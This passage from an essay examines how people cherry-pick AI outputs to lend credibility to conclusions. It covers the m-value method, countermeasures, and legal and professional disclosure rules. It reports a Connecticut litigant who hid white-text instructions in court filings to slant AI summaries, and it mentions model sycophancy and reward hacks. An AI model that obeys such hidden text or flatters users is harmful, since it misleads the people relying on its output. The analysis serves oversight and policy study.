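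Suppose the official reports that the literacy classes lowered test scores by three points. The director obtains 1,000 defensible analyses of the same data, and 12 of them show a fall of three points or more. Then m = 2 × 12/1,000 = 0.024. An analysis picked at random from the 1,000 would have only a 2.4 per cent chance of giving a result this extreme in either direction.

A p-value reflects how much a result would vary with new data under the same analysis, while an m-value reflects how much it would vary with a new analysis of the same data. A result can have a good p-value and a bad m-value. One human analysis of immigration and welfare had a z of −12.2, which makes its p-value practically zero, but its m-value was 0.03.

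With an m-value, the director doesn't need to know how many analyses the official ran, because he can build the comparison set himself. This avoids a recurring problem in the theory of selective disclosure, where nobody can count the runs a presenter has hidden.

### What it found in the immigration study

Researchers rarely had the time to run thousands of analyses of one question, so Miao and colleagues used AI agents. They call the method Agentic Bootstrap, after the bootstrap, a standard way of measuring uncertainty by resampling data. Their comparison set cost about $100 to produce and contained the 4,392 specifications that had passed review in the immigration experiment, pooled from both personas and the agents with no stated view.

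The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from a Z of −5.3 to a Z of 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Measured as effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval (the usual margin for sampling error) of a single analysis, so a reader who looked only at that interval would have missed most of the uncertainty.

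Miao and colleagues then calculated an m-value for each of 897 results from the 42 human teams with a clear view on immigration. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set, 5 per cent of the m-values would have been below 0.05, but 13.5 per cent were. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40 per cent for the human teams and 16.7 per cent for the agents.

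Miao and colleagues read the excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting. It may also arise because human researchers use a wider range of methods than agents do, which would put more of their results at the extremes even if nobody selected anything. About 20 per cent of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. The teams also reported an average of about 21 results each, so they were not each picking out a single favoured result after trying many analyses.

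### Where the m-value can mislead

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value depends on the agents, personas and prompts used to produce the comparison set, and say that users must fix and report the procedure. They also rebuilt the set with a different agent, Codex running GPT-5.4 in place of Claude Code. The m-values from the two sets ranked the human results very similarly (a correlation of 0.93) and fell on the same side of the 0.05 threshold in 93 per cent of cases.

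The 93 per cent agreement is weaker evidence than the correlation. Only 13.5 per cent of the original results were below 0.05, so a method that never flagged anything would have agreed 86.5 per cent of the time. The two sets disagreed on about 63 results, compared with about 121 that the original set had flagged. The ranking seems fairly robust, but whether a particular analysis falls below 0.05 may well depend on the agent. Two systems can also miss the same problems, since both learned statistics from much the same literature.

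Whoever chooses the analyses in the set can also bias the m-value. Suppose the official in the literacy example adds 500 analyses by agents with a "sceptical auditor" persona, and 60 of them show a fall of three points or more. The m-value becomes 2 × 72/1,500, or 0.096, and her result no longer looks unusual. A defender of the programme could lower the m-value by adding analyses of the opposite kind. Somebody without a stake can prevent this by choosing the personas and the number of runs before seeing her result, and a $100 price makes it practical to ask two such people.

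The set also contains less information than 1,000 independent analyses would, because each agent's 100 specifications resemble one another. If the analyses were independent, the margin of error around the m-value of 0.024 would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.04, but the real margin is wider. Miao and colleagues account for this by treating each agent run as a single unit when they calculate uncertainty.

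A more basic objection is that an unusual analysis may be the best one. Suppose the literacy classes once had too many applicants and gave out places by lottery. Ten of the 1,000 analyses use the lottery to compare winners with losers, while the other 990 compare students with people who never applied. The lottery analyses are much better because chance decided who got in, but if they give the ten lowest estimates, all of them will have an m-value of 0.02 or less. Reviewing the analyses for serious errors helps only if it removes the other 990.

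Miao and colleagues describe the m-value as a measure of where a claim stands within a declared set, which reasonably answers this objection. A low value is a reason to ask the official why she chose an unusual method, and "because there was a lottery" is a good reply. People may misuse 0.05 as a pass mark, as they did with p-values.

Even if an analysis has a high m-value, the presenter could have chosen it for its conclusion. In the immigration study, one researcher could report a Z of −4 and another a Z of 2.5, and neither result would fall in the most extreme 5 per cent. When defensible analyses disagree this much, the full range of results is more useful to the director than the m-value of the one she sent him.

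For now, the method works only for numerical results from a fixed dataset. To check a written assessment in a similar way, the director could run the official's file through a hundred neutral prompts and count how many of the answers recommend closure. But he would first have to decide which prompts count as neutral.

### When somebody reads the result

The remaining measures try to change how people read an output. The experiments on motivated reading and AI advice give some idea of what to expect from these measures.

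An official can write down her own judgement before opening the output. If she records that she is 70 per cent sure the programme is failing, she can't later claim that the AI changed her mind, and the director can see how much of the final memo matches what she already thought. But people also cling to answers they have already given. In the South Korean pension experiment, everybody chose a portfolio before seeing the AI's advice, and most then moved only about halfway towards it. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether choosing first made people more stubborn.

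Blinding means hiding which side a result favours until the reader has judged the method. In the death-penalty experiment, students rated the same procedures differently depending on the result. A colleague could remove the findings from an analysis so that the director decides whether he trusts the method before he reads them. This should reduce unequal scrutiny, but it can't reveal selection. The experts who reviewed analyses for Miao and colleagues didn't know which persona had produced them, and they still passed most of the analyses on both sides. Blinding also can't help the official, who has already seen the results.

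Asking for the opposing case has worked well with human readers. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment and told some students to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This instruction largely removed the bias, while telling students to be objective and unbiased did not.

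Giving the task to a chatbot is less reliable. In Batista and Griffiths' number task, a chatbot's counterexamples helped people much less than random examples did. In one configuration, Thomas and colleagues told models to consider evidence that a review might be AI-generated. Most models ignored the instruction, but the share of false "AI" labels rose from 1 per cent to 5 per cent for one version of Grok and 6 per cent for another. Asking a model to consider one side can therefore introduce bias as well as correct it. A chatbot will also write an opposing case whether or not a good one exists, and the official can ask for a weak one and then refute it in her memo.

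Whether a warning works depends on its timing and content. A warning that people will have to justify their judgement works only if it comes before they see the evidence. The ChatGPT label in the British survey slightly lowered the article's perceived accuracy but didn't detectably change support for the policy. A general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally whether the official picked an output from twenty or used the first one she got, so it can't help the director tell which she did. A statement that she tried twenty prompts would help him, if somebody could verify it.

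Of the countermeasures tested, explanations have done worst. They made no detectable difference to the Dutch police officers or the South Korean employees, and in the fact-checker experiment, plausible explanations moved average opinion to the wrong side on three statements. Explanations can help a reader find errors, but someone choosing which AI output to present can pick the one with the best explanation.

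| Measure | Step | Evidence | Remaining loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering for the next model | Before the run | About 73% of hacks failed on the next model, though many may have been flukes | Registering a slanted question |
| Rewriting opinions as questions | Before the run | Odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by a factor of 2.6 to 5.4; no test of accuracy | The opinion appears elsewhere in the chat |
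| Asking in both directions | Before the run | Models often endorse both of two rival options; no direct test of the benefit | Reporting only one answer |
| Training models to disagree | During the run | Newer models resist "right?" but yield to a stated preference | Rewording, reverse psychology or another model |
| Complete logs | During the run | An AI auditor's detection of selective reporting rose from 32% to 67%, with 27% false alarms | Trying prompts outside the logged system |
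| Multiverse reporting | After the run | Shows how far results depend on choices | The presenter picks the specifications |
| m-value | After the run | Two agent systems ranked human results similarly (0.93) | Steering the comparison set, or choosing a common but slanted analysis |
| Judging first | Reading | Leaves a record; effect on bias unclear | Clinging to the first answer |
| Blinding | Reading | Removes the cue behind unequal scrutiny | The presenter selected the output beforehand |
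| Considering the opposite | Reading | Worked on the death-penalty studies; mixed results when a chatbot supplies the case | Asking for a weak opposing case |
| Warnings | Reading | Small effects; a warning of accountability must come before the evidence | General warnings don't identify selected outputs |
| Explanations | Reading | No detectable benefit in two experiments, harm in a third | Selecting the most persuasive explanation |

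## Rules on disclosure, records and responsibility

A department can adopt safeguards voluntarily, but the officials with the most reason to evade them are unlikely to ask for them. Laws, court rules and professional codes can apply to those officials whether or not they agree to them. An official can bias a memo when she words the question, discards unwelcome AI outputs, interprets the rest or presents the results to the director. Most rules written so far deal with how the results are presented.

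### Public decisions

American law addressed convenient reasons for government decisions long before chatbots existed. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. Since *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety, agencies have had to explain how the facts they found led to their decision.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back the commerce secretary's decision to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census because his stated reason was contrived. He had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that he had made up his mind first and that his staff had then looked for a department to make the request. The Court accepted, however, that officials may take office with policies in mind and have their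 staff look for legal support.

If the official worked for a US agency, she could therefore lawfully want to close the literacy programme before she had read the file, but she would be at legal risk if she gave the AI analysis as her reason when it wasn't. The rule against giving a false reason comes closer to a ban on credibility laundering than most newer AI rules, but a breach is hard to prove. A court normally sees only the record the agency compiles, and it allows a wider search only on a strong showing of bad faith. Agencies usually leave internal drafts out of that record, and a government lawyer could argue that a discarded chatbot answer is a draft.

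The main federal guidance on AI is White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It gave agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, have someone who wasn't involved in developing it review that assessment, train the staff who use it, and offer affected people a human review where appropriate. Small pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can waive requirements in writing.

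Testing could cover the wording of the question. If an agency asked an AI "What are the main weaknesses of this programme?" about programmes it knew to be sound, it would soon find that the AI lists weaknesses for those too.

But AI counts as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, people's rights or their access to public programmes. An official who made up her mind beforehand can truthfully tell the compliance office that the chatbot's output wasn't a principal basis for her decision. The safeguards therefore apply least where officials use AI analysis only to support decisions they have already made. The literacy students couldn't enforce the safeguards anyway, because the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

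Britain, Canada and the European Union have taken different approaches:

| Rule | AI it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Government tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly | Publish a record of what the tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make or assist administrative decisions about clients | Publish an impact assessment, notify people, explain decisions and document them |
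| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Listed uses, including some in hiring, public benefits and policing | Let trained people oversee and override the system, and keep automatic logs |

The British and Canadian rules are in force. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, originally due in August 2026, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

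The British records describe a tool but don't cover each use of it. A department could accurately publish that "staff use a chatbot to summarise evaluations, and a manager checks each summary", and the director would still not know about the three outputs the official dropped. Canada's directive requires more information about individual decisions, but it probably wouldn't cover the closure of a whole programme, because that isn't a decision about a particular client.

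Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This warning is useful for somebody who accepts whatever the system produces, but it doesn't address an official who relies on the outputs she likes and distrusts the others. She could even cite the warning as her reason for ignoring the ones she dislikes.

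The Act's logging duty is more promising, because organisations must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and these could include discarded runs. But the duty applies only to high-risk uses, and writing an internal memo on whether a literacy programme is good value is probably not one.

### Evidence in court

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. These requirements also cover an expert who uses AI, but they don't clearly cover a witness who isn't an expert. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin says no rule squarely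 prevents this.

Proposed Rule 707 would fill the gap. The judiciary's advisory committee published a first version in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A party offering AI output without an expert witness would have to meet the same four requirements and notify the other side in advance. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate.

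The committee's draft note also advises judges to ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. These questions could expose discarded runs, but only on the system that produced the evidence. A lawyer who tried nine chatbots before getting the answer she wanted from a tenth could hand over all of the tenth chatbot's records without revealing that she had tried the others.

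Proof of a low error rate doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose voice-matching programs each give a false match 5 per cent of the time. A party that tries ten of them, with unrelated errors, has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false match. If it then brings that program to court, the program's error rate would still truly be 5 per cent.

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Several critics thought the rule unnecessary. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant. The Justice Department argued in a 13-page letter that existing rules already apply, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The department had also cast the only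 committee vote against publishing the proposal. As the federal prosecutor, it would often have to comply with the rule.

Critics also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case as of January 2026 in which anyone had tried to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal trials. Both claims may be true, because the witness searched only for generative AI, while the committee's example of the problem was facial recognition. A search of reported cases can also miss evidence that nobody challenged.

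The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably backfire by encouraging unreliable evidence, presumably because a procedure for admitting AI output without an expert might encourage parties to try it. The revised draft partly addresses this concern by making an expert the norm.

The cost objection is harder to answer. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes fears that the expense of technical experts would favour richer litigants and that parties would use the rule to cause delay. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that companies that sell forensic AI may refuse to reveal their training data and error rates. The rule would hurt defendants who can't afford an expert if they offer AI evidence themselves, but help them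 if the prosecution offers it.

Trial lawyers also complained that the definition, which referred to "machine-generated" evidence, could include ordinary location data and surveillance footage. The revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead, but experts who met the committee in October 2026 still struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The law professor Andrea Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions". Her term seems better because it covers the inference that somebody wants the jury to believe and leaves out the raw data.

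The rule may never take effect. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek comments on the revised text until it had heard from more experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

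Even if Rule 707 takes effect, it wouldn't govern experts who testify, and they can also try several prompts and report only one. Baker Botts found that only a handful of courts have decided how much of an expert's prompts and AI work can enter the record.

Ontario's proposed civil rules address the question more directly. Lawyers who offer AI-generated evidence may have to disclose which system they used, how it was trained, and what inputs and prompts they gave it. A member of the drafting subcommittee describes the plan in Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). Because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, judges would not force anyone to disclose them, but could refuse the evidence if they were withheld. If a party hid its use of AI and the other side found out, the court would presume the evidence inadmissible. In November 2026 the final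 wording still needed the attorney general's approval, though judges already had the draft as a practical guide.

*AI in Litigation*, by Medeiros and Ross, describes a simpler duty in California, where from January 2027 lawyers must disclose AI use in documents they submit to courts and personally check every citation. This should catch invented cases, but a lawyer can comply and still generate twenty accurate analyses and submit only the one that best helps the case. Medeiros and Ross also describe a Connecticut plaintiff who hid instructions in court filings, in white text on a white background, to make AI systems respond favourably. If the other side's lawyers had used AI to summarise those filings, they could have fully disclosed it and still passed on a slanted summary. The court treated the hidden text as serious abuse and withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically.

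### Journals and consultants

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors must disclose how they used AI and take responsibility for the result, and they can't list a chatbot as an author. Researchers who follow CHART, a reporting guideline for studies that test chatbots' health advice, also report the model version, the prompts and how they developed them, which could reveal prompts they abandoned. But CHART doesn't cover a political scientist who uses a chatbot to label speeches. Journals could learn a good deal by asking authors to add one sentence stating how many models and prompts they tried.

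Consultants' duties to disclose AI use and keep records depend largely on their contracts. British government guidance gives buyers optional questions about whether bidders used AI to write their bid and whether they will use it in the work. If Australia's employment department had required disclosure, it would have known about Deloitte's use of AI before publishing the report, but not which claims lacked support. To find that out, a client would need a contract requiring consultants to keep their prompts and outputs and let the client inspect them.

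But the client may be the one who wants a particular conclusion. Neither party to the contract then has any reason to enforce such a term, and the people affected by the report usually can't enforce it.

### Rules for the chatbot

Some rules apply to the model itself, including those OpenAI publishes in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. Under both, a model should avoid flattering users and, by default, treat contested political questions even-handedly. Both also allow it to write a one-sided piece on request. That is reasonable, since debaters and lawyers need such pieces, but it means the official can ask for "the case for closing the programme" and put the answer in her memo under the heading "AI analysis".

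The developers mostly measure compliance themselves. Anthropic has tested even-handedness with pairs of prompts that request the same task from opposite political positions, and a model grades whether Claude helped both sides equally. A chatbot could pass by writing equally good memos for and against the literacy programme, which is fair to the official and her opponents but doesn't help a director who sees only one memo. Anthropic's sycophancy checks are more relevant to the official's case, though they don't directly measure whether an answer leaves out inconvenient evidence.

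### Disclosing the tool or disclosing the runs

Many of these rules rest on the idea that people who know AI was used can judge its output for themselves. Disclosure takes little effort, and whoever signs the document remains responsible for it. Judge McMahon attributed ChatGPT's classifications to the government, and Ascher (2026) concludes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that language models are tools that people can use prudently or irresponsibly. Other judges have also refused to accept AI as an excuse. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose clerk had used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation. If the signer is fully responsible, it may seem excessive to demand the AI outputs she discarded, since nobody demands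 a writer's discarded drafts.

This is a good argument when the official uses a chatbot to help her write. If she argues in her own name that the classes cost too much, the director can judge her reasons, and it doesn't matter how many drafts she threw away.

When an official tells her director that "an AI analysis found poor value for money", she is presenting the output as evidence and inviting the director to give weight to the fact that a machine reached this conclusion. How much weight it deserves depends on how easily she could have obtained the opposite one. A "yes" from a single run can be fairly good evidence, but a "yes" picked from twenty independent runs is worth almost nothing. The label "AI-generated, prompt attached" would be accurate in both cases. An official who wants to cite an AI's finding should therefore have to account for the other runs. If she would rather not do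 that, she can make the argument herself without citing the AI.

Keeping every run raises problems of privacy and volume. The logs may contain students' letters, legal advice and half-formed thoughts that staff would never put in an email. If 200 staff each make 15 runs a day, a department collects 660,000 in a year of 220 working days. Reading each for two minutes would take 22,000 hours, or about 13 people working full time, so the department could open the log only if somebody disputes a memo. It could store the runs automatically for a fixed period and require any memo that cites an AI finding to state how many prompts, models and runs came before it. Checking the official's five outputs would then take ten minutes.

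A harder problem is that people have a reason to hide their use of AI. British readers trusted an article slightly less when it carried a ChatGPT label, so a presenter who discloses AI use may be trusted less than one who hides it. Ontario's presumption against undisclosed AI evidence counters this incentive, but it depends on an opponent who is looking for signs of AI, and the director has no opposing lawyer to do that for him.

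Logs could also discourage careful checking. Someone who words a question to favor each side in turn and tries three models will have a longer log than someone who asks one slanted question. If reviewers treat a long log as a sign of cheating, staff will learn to check less. Reviewers should ask what staff did with the answers they didn't like.

In the humanities-grant case, disclosure alone would probably have changed little. The federal memorandum appeared on 3 April 2025, when the terminations were already under way, and gave agencies a year to comply. Even if its safeguards had been in force, the government could have argued that ChatGPT was only an "intermediary step" and so not a principal basis for the decisions. If Fox had told McDonald where the rationales came from, McDonald would have had another reason to object, but Fox and Cavanaugh overruled the objections he did make. A complete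 record of the runs might have shown whether Fox tried other prompts, but the prompt in his spreadsheet already set a very low bar. A notice in the termination letters would have helped more, because the grantees could have demanded the prompt at once instead of waiting for a judge to order the government to produce a fuller record.
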